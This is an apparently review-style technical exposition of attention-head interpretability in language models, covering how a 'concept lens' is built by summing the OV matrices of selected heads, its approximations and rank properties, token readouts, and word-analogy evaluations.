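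The heads that Lasnier and colleagues call translation heads differ from concept heads. Their vectors are averages over many prompts, so the content of any one sentence largely cancels out. The remaining vector is closer to an instruction to preserve meaning, and it works almost as well when taken from a different language pair. Like function vectors, these averages represent a task, and they are not a test of whether any head carries the meaning of a particular word. A head with a large causal effect also doesn't necessarily write the same thing whenever the task is the same. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) that the heads with the largest effects are largely not those whose outputs stay stable across prompt formats.

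### Two routes to a pronoun

The distinction between concept and token copying has also been useful outside translation. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) applied it to a task that people find trivial and models often get wrong. A text refers to a technician as "he" and then to a customer as "she", and the model has to choose the pronoun for another sentence about the technician. The model could retrieve the technician's pronoun, or it could repeat a pronoun because it appeared recently. Trinley and colleagues treat the first as concept-level copying and the second as token-level copying.

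They looked for heads of each kind by patching between versions of the text with the sentences in a different order, using 50 examples. On 50 new examples, they set the outputs of the top heads to zero, adding one head at a time. These are the results for concept-level copying:

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
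| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

In OLMo-2-1B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, a small group of heads is essential. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the selected heads does no more harm than removing random ones. Token-level copying is spread across more heads. In OLMo-2-13B, accuracy barely changed after Trinley and colleagues removed 61 heads. In two models, removing token-level heads improved accuracy. Removing a single head from Qwen2.5-7B raised it from 0.46 to 0.90. This suggests that the two routes can compete, with the token route favouring the wrong pronoun.

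Trinley and colleagues are independent of the Northeastern group, but their study is not a replication. They used a different test to find their heads and different versions of the models, and by "concept" they mean the pairing of an occupation with a pronoun. Because the pronouns are single tokens, a head could attend to the technician's "he", copy that literal token, and still count as a concept-level head under their test. The two routes may therefore differ more in where the heads attend than in what they write. The results show that copying the right item and copying a recent one can depend on different heads, but they provide little evidence about whether any of these heads carries meaning.

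### Concepts read from images

A closer parallel comes from models that describe images. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) found heads whose attention follows the part of a picture that the model is describing. They identified these heads by their attention patterns, much as the next-token matching score does for induction heads. A follow-up by Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, used patching to choose 32 gaze heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. These 32 had a stronger effect on which part of the image the model read than the top 100 from the attention-based list.

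To test what the gaze heads return, Gandikota and colleagues showed the model pictures of coloured shapes and asked which shape had a given colour, in English, German, French or Chinese. They then moved heads' outputs between runs that differed in both picture and language. Moving the outputs of the 32 gaze heads changed the answer to the other picture's shape in 82.0% of cases and never changed the language. Moving the outputs of a separate group of 16 language heads changed the language in 95.3% of cases and never changed the shape. Moving the outputs of random heads had almost no effect.

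Gandikota and colleagues also made the comparison that the Spanish-Chinese transplant lacks, by summing the gaze heads' outputs for each question and comparing the sums across questions. The cosine similarity was 0.95 for the same picture with questions in two languages, and 0.50 for two pictures with questions in the same language. The outputs thus depend much more on the shape than on the language of the question. They aren't neutral between languages, though, because the top token decoded from the summed output was always the English or Chinese name of the shape, even when the question was in German or French.

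This result could be specific to a vocabulary of only four shapes, so Gandikota and colleagues repeated the test with drawings of 16 objects. The same 32 heads moved the object in only 9.8% of cases. In another 15.5%, the model named whatever its own picture showed at the location from the other run, which suggests that these heads partly pass on where to look. A new search on the object task found 32 heads that moved the object in 86.1% of cases and again never changed the language. Both tasks had separate heads for concept and language, but the heads that carried the concept were partly different. David Bau co-wrote both gaze-head papers and the work on concept heads, so this is further evidence from the same laboratory. These results don't show that gaze heads and concept induction heads are the same components.

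### From a head's output to any hidden state

In all these experiments, the query and key weights still affected each head's output. When Llama-2-7b is about to translate "niño", a concept head can attend strongly to the end of that word and weakly to everything else, so its output comes mainly from that position. Another of the 80 heads may attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and contribute almost nothing. Patching copies each output at the strength it had in the original run.

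The concept lens removes this selection. In the slides, Feucht introduces it by asking what would happen if all of a head's attention were on one word. The head would then write its OV matrix times the hidden state at that word, and the lens performs this multiplication for every selected head at full strength. It can do so for "inals", where concept heads would normally attend, but also for "card", for a comma, or for a hidden state from a layer that the head never reads. Some of these hidden states may not contain a word's meaning. The ablations and transplants support calling the heads' normal outputs "concepts", at least in the Llama models and for multi-token words. Separate tests of the lens are needed to show whether the same weights bring out meaning from hidden states that the heads would normally ignore.

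## How the weights are combined into one matrix

With a ranking of heads in hand, a researcher can build the lens without any training. Feucht and colleagues give the construction for Llama-2-7b in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. It comes down to five steps:

1. Rank all the heads in the model, by concept copying score for a concept lens or by token copying score for a token lens.
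2. Take the top *k* heads. Feucht and colleagues use *k* = 80 for both lenses.
3. For each of these heads, multiply the output matrix *O* by the value matrix *V* to get its OV matrix.
4. Add the *k* OV matrices together, entry by entry. The result is the lens, *L*.
5. Take a hidden state *x* from any position and any layer, and compute *Lx*.

With $C_k$ for the set of chosen heads, steps 3 and 4 amount to

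$$L = \sum_{(l,h)\in C_k} O_{(l,h)}\,V_{(l,h)}$$

*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (Feucht, Krojer et al., 2026) uses the same sum for the verbalization lens, but includes the top 10% of a model's heads instead of a fixed number.

Each head's *V* and *O* have to be multiplied together before the heads are added, because the 128 numbers that a head computes between *V* and *O* have no meaning outside that head. For any invertible 128 × 128 matrix *A*, replacing *V* with *AV* and *O* with *OA*⁻¹ can change all 128 numbers, but the head's output stays the same because *A*⁻¹ and *A* cancel in the product. The first of the 128 numbers in one head therefore has no particular relation to the first in another, and adding value matrices would mix unrelated quantities. OV matrices can be added because each maps one residual stream vector to another, so they all use the same coordinates.

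The sum also discards information, so each head's contribution can't be recovered from *L* alone. The value and output matrices of 80 heads contain about 84 million numbers, while *L* contains 16.8 million.

### What *Lx* equals

A head that puts all its attention on the position with hidden state *x* writes *OVx*. The heads in a layer add their outputs together, so a group of heads that all attend only to *x* would together write

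$$\sum_{(l,h)\in C_k} O_{(l,h)}V_{(l,h)}\,x = \Big(\sum_{(l,h)\in C_k} O_{(l,h)}V_{(l,h)}\Big)x = Lx$$

In the slides, Feucht explains that the method sums over many heads instead of using the best one because the concept heads all seem to work together.

The equation is exact only if all the chosen heads are in the same layer and *x* is the normalized input to those heads. Each layer of Llama-2-7b has 32 heads, so a lens of 80 heads must use at least three layers and can't meet the first condition.

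Even within one layer, the model would rarely write the vector *Lx*, because each head multiplies its contribution by its own attention weight. If every head gave *x* a weight of 0.1, the result would be a tenth of *Lx* and would point in the same direction. But if one head gave *x* a weight of 0.6 and another gave it 0.02, the first would count thirty times as much relative to the second as it does in the lens, and the combined vector could point in a quite different direction. *Lx* therefore represents what the heads could take from a hidden state, which may differ from what they take in a given run.

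The lens gives every head the same coefficient, but a head's influence on *L* also depends on the size of its weights. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reports that the Frobenius norm of OV matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared entries) varies between layers in GPT2-small. If the same is true of Llama-2-7b, heads with larger norms contribute more to *L* than heads with smaller ones, whatever their copying scores. The published formula doesn't rescale the matrices or weight them by score, though someone building a lens could do either.

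### Heads from different layers

Summing over layers assumes that outputs of heads in different layers can be added together, and that a head can read hidden states from a layer other than its own. The first assumption is much safer, because the residual stream is already a sum of such outputs, so they share a set of coordinates. Feucht and colleagues point out that summing across layers worked in research by Todd and colleagues (2024) on function vectors. But each head in that research had run normally and read hidden states at its own layer, so its success supports only the first assumption.

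The lens may apply the value matrix of a head in layer 17 to a hidden state from layer 3, even though training fitted that matrix to hidden states just before layer 17. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this works because hidden states in the middle layers are interchangeable, and they cite Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025). *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* found that models kept most of their accuracy when individual layers were deleted or neighbouring ones were swapped. If layer 17 can still do its job with the input meant for layer 16, the coordinates can't have changed much in between.

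This argument is reasonable for short distances. But swapping neighbours moves a layer by only one place, and small changes can add up over ten or fifteen layers, as in the drift that Belrose and colleagues describe for the tuned lens. The argument also applies only to the middle of the model, while people use the lens on hidden states from the first and last layers too.

Another gap is that Lad and colleagues measured how well the final predictions survived. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a layer in the wrong place could write little of use and also do little harm. The predictions would then survive even though the heads in that layer had failed to read their input properly. But a lens works only if the chosen heads extract the same information from an unfamiliar hidden state as from a familiar one.

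The verbalization lens takes the assumption furthest. Its heads are mostly in late layers, but Feucht and colleagues apply them to image tokens at layer 0 of the language model. They suggest that this may work because layers are interchangeable. Layer 0 is not a middle layer, though, so the sensible words the lens returns there are better evidence than that general argument. A clear readout at layer 0 means that the late heads' weights fit the early hidden state, at least for that information, but an unclear one could mean either that the information is absent or that it is in coordinates these heads can't read.

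It is possible to avoid the problem by applying each head only to the hidden state at its own layer:

$$\sum_{(l,h)\in C_k} O_{(l,h)}V_{(l,h)}\,x^{\,l-1}$$

This would give one vector for each position instead of one for each position and layer. It would be closer to what the heads do, but it couldn't show the layer at which a meaning first appears, and finding that layer is one of the main reasons for using a lens.

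### Normalization

Before the heads of a layer in Llama-2-7b read a hidden state, the model divides it by its root-mean-square size $r(x)$ and multiplies each of the 4,096 dimensions by a learned number called a gain. Each layer has its own set of gains. If $G_l$ is the diagonal matrix with the gains of layer *l*, the chosen heads would write

$$\frac{1}{r(x)}\sum_{(l,h)\in C_k} O_{(l,h)}V_{(l,h)}\,G_l\,x$$

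The published formulas for the concept, token and verbalization lenses omit both $r(x)$ and $G_l$, and the two omissions have different consequences.

Leaving out $r(x)$ does not change the ranked list of tokens decoded from one hidden state. This factor is a positive number shared by every head, so it scales *Lx* without changing its direction, and the final normalization in the logit lens removes differences in length.

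Leaving out the normalization can matter when the analyst combines several hidden states. Feucht and colleagues test word analogies by computing $La - Lb + Lb'$, where *a*, *b* and *b'* could be the hidden states for "Athens", "Greece" and "China". Each hidden state has its own value of *r*. Suppose that *r* is 1 for "Athens" and "China" and 1.25 for "Greece". With normalization, the sum would be $La - 0.8\,Lb + Lb'$, so omitting it gives "Greece" a quarter more weight than it would have in the heads. The effect may be small in practice, because words in the same position after the same prefix probably have hidden states of similar size. Sums of raw hidden states, the baseline in these tests, have the same problem.

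The gains make some dimensions larger and others smaller before *V* is applied, so leaving them out changes the direction of *Lx* even for a single hidden state. It also changes the relative weight of heads in different layers. If the gains in layer 20 are generally twice as large as those in layer 10, a lens without gains gives layer 20 heads half the weight they should have relative to layer 10 heads. Replacing each *V* with $VG_l$ before step 3, using the gains of the head's layer, corrects both errors. This adds no computation once *L* exists.

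The correction depends on the model. Pythia-6.9b also subtracts each hidden state's mean from all its dimensions. This step is linear, so it fits into the matrix in the same way. OLMo-2-7b normalizes the combined output of the attention heads instead of their input, so its gains multiply the OV matrix from the left. The divisor depends on every head in the layer, including those the lens leaves out.

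### What later layers would have done

In a working model, whatever a head writes passes through all the later layers before it affects the prediction. The lens stops at the head's output, so it leaves out this later processing, including interactions between the chosen heads. If one is in layer 10 and another in layer 17, the later head can read what the earlier one wrote, which gives a term of the form $O_{17}V_{17}O_{10}V_{10}\,x$, where the subscripts give only the layer numbers. *L* contains no such products because it applies all the heads in parallel to the same hidden state.

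The omission probably harms the concept lens more than the verbalization lens. Concept heads tend to be in early-to-middle layers, and their copying scores depend on what later heads do with their output, but the lens leaves those later heads out. On the project's website, Feucht and colleagues speculate that MLPs in later layers have learned to work on the vectors that concept heads write. Merullo and colleagues (2023) found that late MLPs in GPT2-Medium write something like a "get the capital" vector, which makes the model output "Warsaw" when added to "Poland". If Llama-2-7b does the same, a concept head's output serves partly as input to operations that the lens leaves out.

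Verbalization heads write close to the end of the model, so stopping at their output skips less processing than it does for concept heads. But they are also farther from the early hidden states that people apply them to. Reading across layers is therefore the more doubtful approximation for verbalization heads, while stopping at the output is the more doubtful one for concept heads.

An experiment by Feucht and colleagues with Qwen3-VL-8B avoids both. They left the heads in place and forced them to attend to an image token showing a bird's wing, and the model output "feathers". Each head reads the hidden state at its own layer, and the later layers process the result as usual. Feucht and colleagues describe the lens as a quick approximation of this procedure. Redirecting attention takes a separate run of the model for every image token, while the lens takes one run for the whole image and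 then two matrix multiplications per hidden state, one by *L* and one by the unembedding.

### Shared value weights and biases

In Llama-2-7b, every head has its own value matrix. Many newer models save memory by sharing them. In Llama-3-8b, groups of four heads have one value matrix between them, though each head keeps its own output matrix and its own attention weights. The formula still works if the builder uses the shared *V* for each head. When all four heads in a group are on the list, their part of the sum simplifies to

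$$(O_1 + O_2 + O_3 + O_4)\,V$$

All four heads read the same 128 numbers from a hidden state and differ only in what they write.

Pythia-6.9b also adds constants, called biases, to its value vectors. With a bias *b*, a head that attends only to *x* writes $OVx + Ob$. Attention weights add up to 1, so the head adds the same *Ob* wherever it attends. The lens leaves out this constant. Including it would shift every *Lx* by the same vector, which could change the top token in a readout but not the difference between two *Lx* vectors. Llama-2-7b has no biases in its attention layers.

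### When heads cancel

Adding matrices can remove information that every head on the list carries. Two simplified heads show how. Both read a hidden state along one direction *v*, and they write along the same direction *o* with opposite signs:

$$M_1 = o\,v^{\top} \qquad M_2 = -\,o\,v^{\top}$$

If *v* · *x* is 3, one head writes 3*o* and the other writes −3*o*. Either output is enough to recover the 3. But $M_1 + M_2$ is zero, so a lens made from both heads returns the zero vector for every hidden state.

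If both heads attended to *x* equally in the same layer, their outputs would also cancel in the model. However, their attention weights can differ. With weights of 0.7 and 0.1, the two heads together write 0.6 × 3*o*, so the information is not lost. The lens fixes both weights at 1, so their outputs always cancel there.

Information can also be lost when two heads read different directions but write to the same one. If one head reads *v* and the other reads *u*, their sum writes $(v\cdot x + u\cdot x)\,o$. A hidden state with $v\cdot x = 3$ and $u\cdot x = -3$ then produces the same output as one where both values are 0. An analyst could keep everything the heads read by concatenating the 128 numbers from each head, but the resulting list of 10,240 numbers for 80 heads has no direct translation into tokens.

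The selection of heads offers some protection against their outputs cancelling in the sum. Every concept head with a positive score raises the probability of the right token on average, so the useful parts of their outputs should mostly point the same way. If they do, adding the heads together makes the shared content more prominent. For example, if each of 80 heads writes the same vector of length 1 for a word's meaning, plus an unrelated vector of length 1 in a random direction, the shared parts add up to a length of 80, while the unrelated parts add up to only about √80, or 9. Relative to the unrelated content, the shared content is then almost nine times as prominent in the sum as in any one head.

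Real heads won't be this tidy. Those far down the list have very small copying scores, and the score doesn't measure anything a head writes besides the word to copy. Two concept heads could write the same word but differ in its grammatical number or tense. Summing them would then weaken the grammatical information, which is useful in a concept lens but could mislead someone into concluding that the heads carry no such information.

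### Full rank

A single head in Llama-2-7b can read at most 128 independent directions, so its OV matrix has rank at most 128. The rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks. For 80 heads, this upper bound is 80 × 128 = 10,240, which exceeds the 4,096 dimensions of a hidden state. *L* can therefore have full rank, meaning that no direction in the hidden state is lost completely. Even 32 heads would be enough if no two of them read or wrote overlapping directions. Feucht and colleagues found that both the concept lens and the token lens appeared to be full-rank.

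The lens matrix *L* is full-rank, which complicates the description of a lens as isolating a "concept subspace". Projecting onto a subspace, a set of directions within the larger space, deletes everything outside it. A full-rank matrix deletes nothing, so in principle one could multiply *Lx* by the inverse of *L* and recover all of *x*, including spelling and grammar. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that their lenses don't project onto a strict subspace, although their paper's conclusion still calls them low-rank. In the slides, Feucht admits to having had a "whole story" about a semantic subspace that this result undermined.

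*L* can still favour some information very strongly. Any square matrix can be written as

$$L = \sum_{r=1}^{d} \sigma_r\,p_r\,q_r^{\top}$$

where the $q_r$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and so are the $p_r$. The lens measures how far *x* extends along $q_r$, multiplies the result by the singular value $\sigma_r$, and writes it along $p_r$. Full rank only means that no singular value is exactly zero. If one is 10 and another is 0.01, the lens makes the first direction a thousand times more prominent than the second, which for most purposes is as good as deleting the second. Feucht and colleagues found that word analogies worked about as well with only the 256 largest singular values, so the tasks they tested don't depend on the full rank.

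Even with 256 singular values, *L* would not strictly be a projection. A projection leaves any vector already in its subspace unchanged. Like the OV matrix of a single head, *L* reads along one set of directions and writes along another. "The concept subspace" could therefore mean either the directions the heads read from or the directions they write to, which may differ.

Shared value matrices can lower the limit on the rank of *L*. If 80 heads in Llama-3-8b formed 20 complete groups, they would read at most 20 × 128 = 2,560 dimensions, and *L* could not have full rank. The limit would be 10,240 again if all 80 came from different groups. The same number of heads can therefore give lenses with very different properties in two models of similar size.

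### How much heads overlap

Whether the heads in a lens reinforce each other, cancel or simply cover different ground depends on how similar their matrices are. The size of the lens provides a check. If $M_h$ is the OV matrix of head *h*, then

$$\|L\|_F^2 = \sum_h \|M_h\|_F^2 + 2\sum_{h<h'} \langle M_h, M_{h'}\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries of two matrices and adding up the results. Dividing the left side by the first sum on the right gives a ratio that anyone with the weights can calculate. It is 0 for the two heads that cancel, about 1 for heads that have nothing to do with each other, and *k* for *k* identical heads.

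For two simplified heads $o\,v^{\top}$ and $o'\,v'^{\top}$, the term in angle brackets equals $(o\cdot o')(v\cdot v')$. It is zero if the heads read or write perpendicular directions, so heads cancel or reinforce each other systematically only if they overlap in both what they read and what they write. In Llama-3-8b, four heads share a value matrix and so overlap completely in what they read. Whether they cancel or reinforce each other then depends on their output matrices. For a single hidden state, an overlap in writing is enough, as in the example with values of 3 and −3. The ratio is only a rough first estimate because it treats all directions in the hidden state as equally common, which they aren't.

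Several papers from 2026 measure overlap between subspaces. *The Geometry of Learning (2026)* uses a standard formula for two subspaces of the same dimension *m*, each described by a matrix (*U* and *W*) whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1:

$$\text{overlap}(U,W) = \frac{\|U^{\top}W\|_F^2}{m}$$

The result is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random subspaces have an expected overlap of *m*/*d*, which for two heads in Llama-2-7b is 128/4,096, or about 3%. This is the baseline for any claim that heads share a subspace. An overlap of 6% would be twice the baseline, but the heads would still have very little in common.

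The Projection Kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues is the same quantity without the division by *m*. It is roughly the number of dimensions two heads share, and the chance level in Llama-2-7b is 4 out of 128. They used it on GPT2-small to compare what earlier heads write with what later heads read, which measures how heads feed into one another rather than how alike they are. They looked at the 20 strongest links into each of the query, key and value weights. The key links included known connections from previous-token heads to induction heads. Only one of the value links joined two heads whose roles were already known. Value links produce terms like $O_{17}V_{17}O_{10}V_{10}$, which a lens leaves out, so these interactions seem harder to interpret than those that control attention.

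Yamagiwa and colleagues also compared their measure with an older one from Elhage and colleagues, which gives more weight to directions where the matrices are strong. The rank correlations between the two measures were 0.84 to 0.89 across all pairs of heads, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure. Yamagiwa and colleagues prefer to ignore the strength of each direction because it can hide how much whole subspaces overlap. Strength matters for a lens, though, because *L* adds the matrices at their actual size, and two heads can share many directions that neither uses much.

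In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant evidence on heads that work together. They split the weights of a small language model (four layers and 67 million parameters) into simple parts and examined which parts the model needs for a given behaviour. They found that attention to the previous token was spread across several heads in one layer. They then compared what these heads read and write, giving more weight to directions that matter in text where the behaviour occurs. The heads overlapped very little in what they read, and they wrote largely to different subspaces. One possible reason, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest, is that several heads can read more from the residual stream than one head could.

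The pattern was slightly different for heads that attend to earlier punctuation, line breaks and other boundaries in the text. These heads also read from fairly different subspaces, but the subspaces they wrote to overlapped somewhat more than those of random matrices.

If concept heads are like this, a sum over 80 of them covers much more of the hidden state than any single head, which fits the full rank that Feucht and colleagues found. Large-scale cancellation would be unlikely because the heads would rarely read the same thing, but the idealized case, where every head writes the same meaning vector and the rest averages out, would be equally unlikely. These are guesses from a model about a hundredth the size of Llama-2-7b and from heads in a single layer that have a different function. Applying the same comparison to the 80 concept heads would be straightforward and would be more informative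 about the lens than its rank is.

Bushnaq and colleagues also found that the parts they identified often span several heads, and that one head can contribute to several behaviours. The head they examined most closely puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and it also helps the model attend to earlier text boundaries. Concept heads other than head 14.1 may therefore also add weights for other functions to the lens.

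## Turning the lens output into words

Multiplying a hidden state by the lens gives another list of 4,096 numbers, which is no easier to read than the original. To get words from it, Feucht and colleagues treat *Lx* as if it were the model's last hidden state. They apply the final normalization and the unembedding, as in the logit lens, and look at which tokens score highest. The formula that Feucht and colleagues give for the verbalization lens also describes the procedure for text:

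$$\text{readout}(x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(Lx)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding and "norm" is the final normalization. Without *L*, this is the ordinary logit lens.

### What the extra matrix changes

The final normalization in Llama-2-7b works like the one before each layer's heads, but with its own gains. If *G* is the diagonal matrix of these gains and $u_t$ is the unembedding's row for token *t*, the score of that token is

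$$s_t = \frac{u_t \cdot G L x}{r(Lx)} = \frac{(L^{\top} G\, u_t)\cdot x}{r(Lx)}$$

The divisor is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A token's rank depends on how far *x* extends along that token's direction. For each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7b's vocabulary, the logit lens uses the direction $G u_t$, and the OV lens replaces it with $L^{\top} G\, u_t$ without changing the hidden state.

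As an invented example, suppose that *b*, *n* and *e* are perpendicular directions of length 1, that all gains are 1, and that the hidden state is $x = 2b + 5n$. The selected heads read the meaning "bird" from *b*. The unembedding's row for "are", a likely next word, points along *n*, and its row for "bird" points along *e*. The logit lens scores "are" at 5 and "bird" at 0 (before the division by *r*). A lens *L* that turns *b* into 3*e* and shrinks *n* to a tenth of its length gives $Lx = 6e + 0.5n$, which scores "bird" at 6 and "are" at 0.5.

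Feucht and colleagues describe the lens as focusing the logit lens on the right subspace. In this example, the lens also has to move the meaning of "bird" from *b* to *e*. Deleting *n* alone would remove "are" from the top of the list, but "bird" would still score 0, because its meaning lies along *b*, which the unembedding doesn't associate with that word.

Because of the final normalization, the lens always returns a ranked list of tokens, even when the heads extract very little. Suppose they extract ten times less from a comma than from "inals", so that *Lx* is a tenth as long. The normalization scales both vectors to about the same size, so the comma's list may look just as convincing. The probabilities help somewhat, since a vector that points towards no particular token will usually give every token a low probability. In their figures for image tokens, Feucht and colleagues print a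 token in grey if its probability is below 0.10. But a very short vector can still happen to point towards some token, so it would be sensible to report the length of *Lx* as well.

### Why readable words might come out

A copying head affects the prediction by making some token more likely. A head near the end of the model can do this most directly by writing along that token's row in the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues tested for this kind of copying in small models by multiplying OV matrices directly by the unembedding. Token induction heads are often in late layers, so we have good reason to expect readable output from the token lens.

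The case for the concept lens is weaker. Its heads are mostly earlier in the model, and in the translation experiment the later layers turned their vectors for "niño" into a Chinese word. A vector that can lead to different words in different prompts doesn't need to be close to the unembedding row of any of them.

It is plausible that the concept lens gives readable output, because the unembedding eventually scores whatever a head writes, unless a later component removes it. If a concept head's output for birds pointed towards "Tuesday" and "invoice", it would raise the scores of those tokens whenever the head copied the name of a bird, and training would tend to correct this. But training could also correct it by having later layers cancel the unwanted part, so readable output isn't guaranteed.

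A nonsensical readout can therefore mean either that the heads extract nothing useful from the hidden state or that they extract something only later layers can use. An analyst can partly avoid this ambiguity by comparing transformed hidden states with one another, which doesn't require the unembedding.

### Three kinds of cardinals

The published example of a concept lens readout on text uses the word "cardinals" in Llama-2-7b. Feucht and colleagues placed the word in three contexts. For each, they took the hidden state at "inals" at every layer, multiplied it by the concept lens and decoded the result into tokens. Depending on the context, the decoded tokens related to sports, Catholicism or birds. "Cardinals" can refer to American sports teams, the clergy who elect the pope, or a family of songbirds.

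The tokens "card" and "inals" are the same each time, and the lens is a fixed matrix, so the readouts can differ only because the context changes the hidden state. The three readouts must be identical before the first layer, and they can separate only after attention has brought in information from earlier in the prompt.

The example also helps show whether concept heads pass on more than a word's identity, which the copying scores leave open. The readout for "cardinals" differs across the three contexts, so at least one head in the lens must pass on more than which word it is.

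When the lens returns Catholic words at "inals" in a passage about the Vatican, they could reflect the sense of "cardinals" or only the topic of the text, since many positions in such a passage may carry information about the Church. One way to check would be to replace "cardinals" with a neutral word such as "visitors" and apply the lens there. If Catholic words still ranked highest, the original output would be weak evidence of how the model represents "cardinals".

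The concept lens also needs to be compared with the raw logit lens. The logit lens's readout at "inals" probably changes with the context too, since different words tend to follow the name of a baseball team than a mention of clergy. A change in readout therefore wouldn't distinguish the concept lens, but returning words for what the cardinals are would, if the logit lens returns words for what comes next.

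This example illustrates the lens with one word that the researchers chose. No one seems to have measured how often the concept lens gives the right sense over a labelled set of texts. Feucht and colleagues' accuracy figures for word analogies come from comparing transformed vectors with one another, so they don't show how good the readouts are. A proper test would need sentences with ambiguous words, a label for each word's sense, and a list of acceptable tokens for each sense, fixed in advance. It would also run the logit lens and a lens made from 80 random heads on the same sentences. Without such a test, we can't know whether "cardinals" is typical or unusually clear.

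### The current token instead of the next one

The token lens uses the same procedure with the OV matrices of token induction heads. In a Bluesky post, Feucht (2025) explained that it shows the current token, whereas the logit lens shows the model's predictions for the next token.

One would expect this from the heads' role in copying. In the "waxwing" example, a token induction head at the second "w" has to copy "ax". But the hidden state at "ax" also contains the model's prediction of the next token, which may well be "wing". If the head copied that prediction, the model would skip a piece and write "wwing". To copy correctly, the head's value and output weights have to pick up the token at the attended position and mostly ignore the prediction there.

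The token lens and the logit lens both end with the unembedding, so the difference must come from *L*, which moves information about the current token into the directions that the unembedding uses for predictions. Kaplan and colleagues instead decode with the input embedding matrix. Their method depends on the hidden state still resembling the token's input embedding, whereas the token lens uses a conversion that the model learned for copying.

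The concept lens should also describe the current word, since concept heads attend to the end of the word they copy. At "inals", the last token of "cardinals", the concept lens should therefore favour words related to birds or clergy. The token lens should favour "inals" itself, and the logit lens should favour possible next words, such as "are".

The last of these expectations may not hold at every layer. The last position of a multi-token word loses information about the individual tokens in the early layers, so the token lens may stop returning "inals" after a few layers but continue to work on a single-token word such as "birds". It may also work better on the random strings the researchers used to choose the token heads, because the tokens in those strings don't form a word. Comparing these cases layer by layer would show whether the token lens depends on information that the model tends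 to discard.

### What a list of single tokens leaves out

Even a perfect lens can return only tokens from the model's vocabulary. Llama-2-7b has no token for "Cardinals", so a readout at "inals" cannot include the whole word as a single label. Most names are also missing from the vocabulary. Feucht and colleagues chose the concept heads for their ability to copy subjects such as "Paul Chambers", but the readout cannot return his full name. At best it could list associated words such as "bass" and "jazz", which would fit many other musicians as well.

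The readout may also return a fragment of a word. In the slides, Feucht gives the examples of "patrolling", which the tokenizer splits into "pat" and "rolling", and "northeastern", which it splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The model has to start either word with its first piece, so a head that copies the word may favour that piece. An "n" at the top of the list is obviously a fragment, but an analyst could easily mistake "pat" for a gentle touch or a man's name. The first piece of "New York City" is also an ordinary word, and "New" could be the start of hundreds of other names.

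Even everyday objects often lack a single-token name. COCO, a standard set of labelled photographs, has 80 object categories. Feucht and colleagues found that only 56 of the category names are single tokens in three of the models they studied, and only 51 in the fourth, Llava-Next-34B. They left out the other categories when they measured how well their lens detects objects, so their results don't cover the names that are hardest to decode. Llama-2-7b probably has fewer single-token names than the Qwen3 models in that study, because its vocabulary is about a fifth of the size.

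Conversely, several tokens can share one meaning. Vocabularies often have separate tokens for "bird", "birds" and "Bird", and for the same strings with a space in front. If six such tokens each have a probability of 0.09, the readout gives birds a total probability of 0.54, but each token falls below a threshold of 0.10. Scoring readouts by the probability of a single token therefore underestimates the lens's performance, but adding up the variants requires deciding which ones to include.

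Some labels may not be in English. Readouts from the Qwen3-VL models are often in Chinese, which Feucht and colleagues attribute to the models' Chinese origin. A scorer that accepts only English words would count a correct Chinese label as a mistake. A label's language also isn't good evidence of how the hidden state represents the word. If the heads' output is neutral between languages, as Feucht and colleagues suspect, the label's language may depend mainly on how the unembedding's rows are arranged.

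Many meanings have no one-word name in any language. A hidden state might represent that a dog bit a man, and the readout could return "dog", "bite" and "man" in that order. It would return the same three words if the man had bitten the dog. A ranked list scores each token but doesn't show how the tokens relate, and decoding more tokens wouldn't add that information. Methods that generate whole phrases from a hidden state can express these relations, but they involve more of the model's own processing.

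## Word analogies as a test of the lens

Researchers can use word analogies to test a lens without turning its output into tokens. Each analogy has a right answer, so they can report an accuracy instead of showing examples. Feucht and colleagues applied this test to the concept lens and the token lens in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, a short workshop paper. Their results are the main quantitative evidence for either lens on text.

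### The parallelogram

The test goes back to word2vec, a method from Google that gives every word one fixed vector. A small network learns these vectors by predicting words from the words around them. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, reported that simple arithmetic on the vectors could answer analogy questions. Starting from "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". In the same way, Athens − Greece + China should land near Beijing. If the arithmetic works exactly, the four words are the corners of a parallelogram:

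$$a - b = a' - b'$$

Here $(a, b)$ is one pair, such as Athens and Greece, and $(a', b')$ is another, such as Beijing and China. The offset $a - b$ represents the relation between a capital and its country.

Mikolov and colleagues built a test set of nearly 20,000 word analogy questions covering 14 relations, five about meaning and nine about grammar. In one comparison, their skip-gram vectors were right on 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions.

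The hidden states of a language model aren't trained to form parallelograms, and they don't always do so. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) compared eleven sources of word vectors on another collection of analogies. Two commercial models, ADA and PaLM, did better than the older methods, but word2vec and a similar method called GloVe often ranked above open-source language models.

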